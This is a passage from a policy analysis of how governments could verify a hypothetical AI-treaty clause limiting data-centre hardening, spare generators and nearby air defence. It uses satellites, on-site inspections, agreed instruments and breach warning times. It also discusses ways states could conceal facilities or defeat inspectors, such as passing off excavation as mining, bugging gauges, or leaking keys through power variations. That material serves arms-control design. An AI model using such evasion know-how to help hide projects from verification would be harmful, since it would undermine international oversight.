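Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the visible stages, from site clearing and foundations through steel framing and roofing to cooling equipment. In April 2025, the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. These images were free, so a government with its own satellites should notice a pit deep enough for an underground hall.

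Photographs show much less about the strength of a building. From above, a roof with 30 centimetres of concrete looks much like one with 60. Clouds can also block the view. If each weekly pass has a 50% chance of a clear view, there is about a 6% chance of seeing nothing for four weeks. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, so a government would want both radar and optical satellites.

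Watching a known site is much easier than finding a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres can look too generic to identify unless the observer already knows where they are. The research group Epoch AI runs a public database, *AI Data Centers*, which covered 75 sites in August 2026. It fills gaps in the satellite record with building permits and thermal video from drones, but a foreign government could hardly fly drones over a rival's secret project.

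Underground sites are a particular worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that a state could hide a data centre in a mine or cavern, generate its power off the grid and pass the digging off as mining or civil engineering. Intelligence agencies have sensors that can detect underground construction, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that these may not distinguish a data centre from other underground sites. The seabed is a less likely hiding place. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a data centre needs, and outsiders can track most of them.

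### Inspecting the bare structure

Inspectors can measure what satellites can't, and the best time for them to visit a data centre is after the walls and roof are up but before any computers arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar at nuclear plants, where its inspectors check the design on site during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Data centre inspectors could also measure the concrete and look for basements.

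Inspectors should also check the columns and foundations, because an owner might pass the inspection and thicken the roof later. Thirty centimetres of concrete over a hall of 100,000 square feet weighs roughly 6,700 tonnes, which an ordinary light roof couldn't carry. If the columns are far stronger than the declared roof needs, the owner may be planning to add to it.

This inspection has to be repeated for each new building, since AI campuses grow in phases. It also comes too late for data centres that are already running when an agreement starts. For those, governments would have to rely on old satellite photographs and building records until the owner emptied a hall to replace its chips.

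### Visits after the computers arrive

Once a site is running, inspectors could stay outside the computer halls and look only at the exterior, power and cooling. Counting the equipment works well when the limit is a plain number. In 2024 the AI company xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 turbines, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

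A limit on spares is much harder to check from the air, because an observer has to know how much equipment the site needs. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, while the published figure was 300. That range is too wide for enforcing a 15% limit on spare generators. An inspector on the ground could read the rating on each machine, measure the fuel tanks and compare the results with the site's electricity meter, but would still miss generators stored in a distant warehouse.

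Permanent monitors at the gates would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and rates this as highly feasible within two years, given strong political will. The precedent is START, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. The proposal is meant to stop chips from disappearing, but the same monitors would notice the 350 or so truckloads of concrete needed for the thicker roof.

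Scher and colleagues go much further in their draft treaty. They want continuous on-site checks of what the chips are doing, and would switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. They point out that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. A halt on AI development may need that much access, but a limit on roofs and generators doesn't. The difficult case is a group of sites, each below the clause's size limit, that might be working as one project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI inspectors could one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied.

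### Foreign inspectors in secure buildings

Even a short visit conflicts with theft protection. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that American companies should design and build secure rooms using American citizens, and that builders must protect the plans. It also suggests identity checks and random searches at the site entrance. At a finished SL5 site, an inspector would need the same continuous escort as any other outsider. A foreign inspector could learn where cables enter the building, hide a listening device in a wall or identify employees worth recruiting. Knowing the layout would help someone plan a strike, which a supporter of MAIM might accept, but it would help a thief just as much.

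The American rules allow exceptions. The official who approves a secure room may accept non-citizens on the construction crew if the builders take documented precautions. Visitors may enter even the most restricted kind of area if staff lock away everything they aren't cleared to see and a fully briefed person watches them throughout. One chapter covers officers from close allies who work inside American secure rooms. These exceptions show that outsiders can enter a building without learning its secrets, but the drafters weren't thinking of inspectors from a hostile power.

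**Inspection before equipment is installed** removes most of the conflict. Because the standard secure-room wall is light, an owner can build the shell, let inspectors measure it, search it for devices after they leave, and then build the secure rooms inside. The inspectors would see the columns and the roof but not the final layout. This is harder if the shielding is part of the shell, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to design shielding into the construction as far as possible. Owners who expected inspections would have to put the shielding in the interior walls instead.

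**Managed access** lets the host control what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment or fixing their route. The inspectors need some say over where they look, or the host will show them only the parts that comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, and this would work for roofs too. If an owner has illegally thickened a fifth of a roof, ten measurements at random points have an 89% chance of finding it.

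**Agreed instruments** are devices that both sides have examined. Inspectors could bring ten identical gauges for measuring concrete and let the host choose one for the visit and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had bugged one gauge, the host would have a 90% chance of taking it apart. Cameras with tamper-evident seals, like those the IAEA uses, could monitor the generator yard between visits.

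A shared electricity meter needs more care, because fine variations in power can reveal what a computer is doing. Limiting it to one reading an hour would be much safer. As with radio leaks from a secure room, the main risk is to encryption keys. Even then, a dishonest employee could leak a key in less than 11 days by varying the power to send one bit per reading, so the people who control the power shouldn't have access to the keys.

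Baker and colleagues think hosts would trust a third-party inspector more than a rival, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office could hire citizens of other countries for some of the work. Inspectors don't need an intelligence service to measure concrete, so a third party seems the better choice for routine visits. Rival governments could still tell it where to look, as they often have with the IAEA.

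### How fast an owner could break each limit

A check is useful only if it leaves time to respond. If a government photographs each site once a week and needs another two weeks to interpret the images, it may take 21 days to recognise a breach. The warning time is the time left after that before the owner finishes the work. The times below are rough, and those for roofs and spare equipment are only illustrative.

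| Breach | Time to complete | Warning left after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defences too close to a site | Days | None |
| Extra fuel in existing tanks | Days | None |
| Spare generators and cooling units | Four months, or weeks if already in storage | About three months, or almost none |
| Thicker roof on a finished hall | Four months | About three months |
| Additional surface site | 18 to 30 months | 17 to 29 months |
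| Underground hall | More than three years | About three years or more |

A ban on burial can therefore work with infrequent checks. Even if analysts missed the first six months of digging, they would still have years to demand an explanation. The fuel limit is also easy to fix, by applying it to the capacity of the tanks instead of the amount of fuel in them.

Mobile air defence is a much bigger problem. The clause keeps launchers 50 kilometres away, but a truck can cover that distance in an hour, and doubling the distance would add only another hour. Governments also could not copy the ABM Treaty's ban on mobile launchers, because armies rely on mobile anti-aircraft missiles for ordinary defence. They could ban preparations that take longer, such as building permanent launch pads and burying command links near a site, but a mobile battery can operate without these.

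A rival would do better to assume that the owner will move air-defence launchers to its sites. An attacker needs 15 weapons to disable a project built to the clause's limits at three locations. If the owner moves a battery of 16 interceptors to each location, and each battery stops 70% of the eight weapons it can engage, the attacker needs 33. A rival that keeps 33 weapons available doesn't need warning that the launchers are moving, but one that keeps only 15 may feel it has to strike as soon as the first launcher moves. The limit on air defence could therefore make a crisis more dangerous if either side relied on it.

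### Signs of a breach and innocent explanations

Most signs of a breach also have a harmless explanation, and the clause itself permits some of the things that would look suspicious.

| Sign | Possible breach | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep excavation | Underground hall | Mine, road tunnel or flood-water tank | Whether large power and cooling connections follow |
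| New power lines to a disused mine | Hidden data centre | Reopened mine, or a permitted vault for stored data | Whether ore comes out; how much heat the site gives off |
| Thick wall or earth bank beside a hall | Blast protection | Flood works | Whether it follows the low ground or surrounds the equipment |
| Nets or screens over generators | Cover for concrete or extra machines | Defence against small drones | A short-notice visit |
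| New rows of generators | Excess spares | Next phase of the site, or a late grid connection | Building permits and the electricity meter |
| Launchers or radar nearby | Banned air defence | Exercise, transit or defence of a city | Advance notice and how long they stay |
| Large new building elsewhere | Undeclared fourth location | Warehouse, factory or unrelated data centre | Cooling equipment and chip deliveries |

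False alarms will be common even if the analysts are good. Suppose a country begins 200 large excavations a year and one of them hides a data centre. If analysts flag 90% of hidden data centres and 5% of innocent digs, they will flag about 11 sites a year, and each will have only about an 8% chance of hiding a data centre. Threatening a strike on that evidence would be reckless. A right to visit a dozen suspect sites a year would settle nearly all of these cases. Military bases would be the hardest to open to inspectors, which is another reason to keep AI projects off them.

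Anyone hiding a project also has to keep its builders and staff quiet. Baker and colleagues expect an underground or disguised site to involve more accomplices than an ordinary one, and so more potential whistleblowers and spies. They should be more likely to expose a huge excavation than a small site in an existing building. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would reach the clause's threshold.

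For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to track the chips themselves, starting at the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. If inspectors could account for nearly all of a country's AI chips, an unexplained tunnel would be much less alarming, because few chips would be left to put in it. But millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper, and they knew of no central register of the chips' locations.
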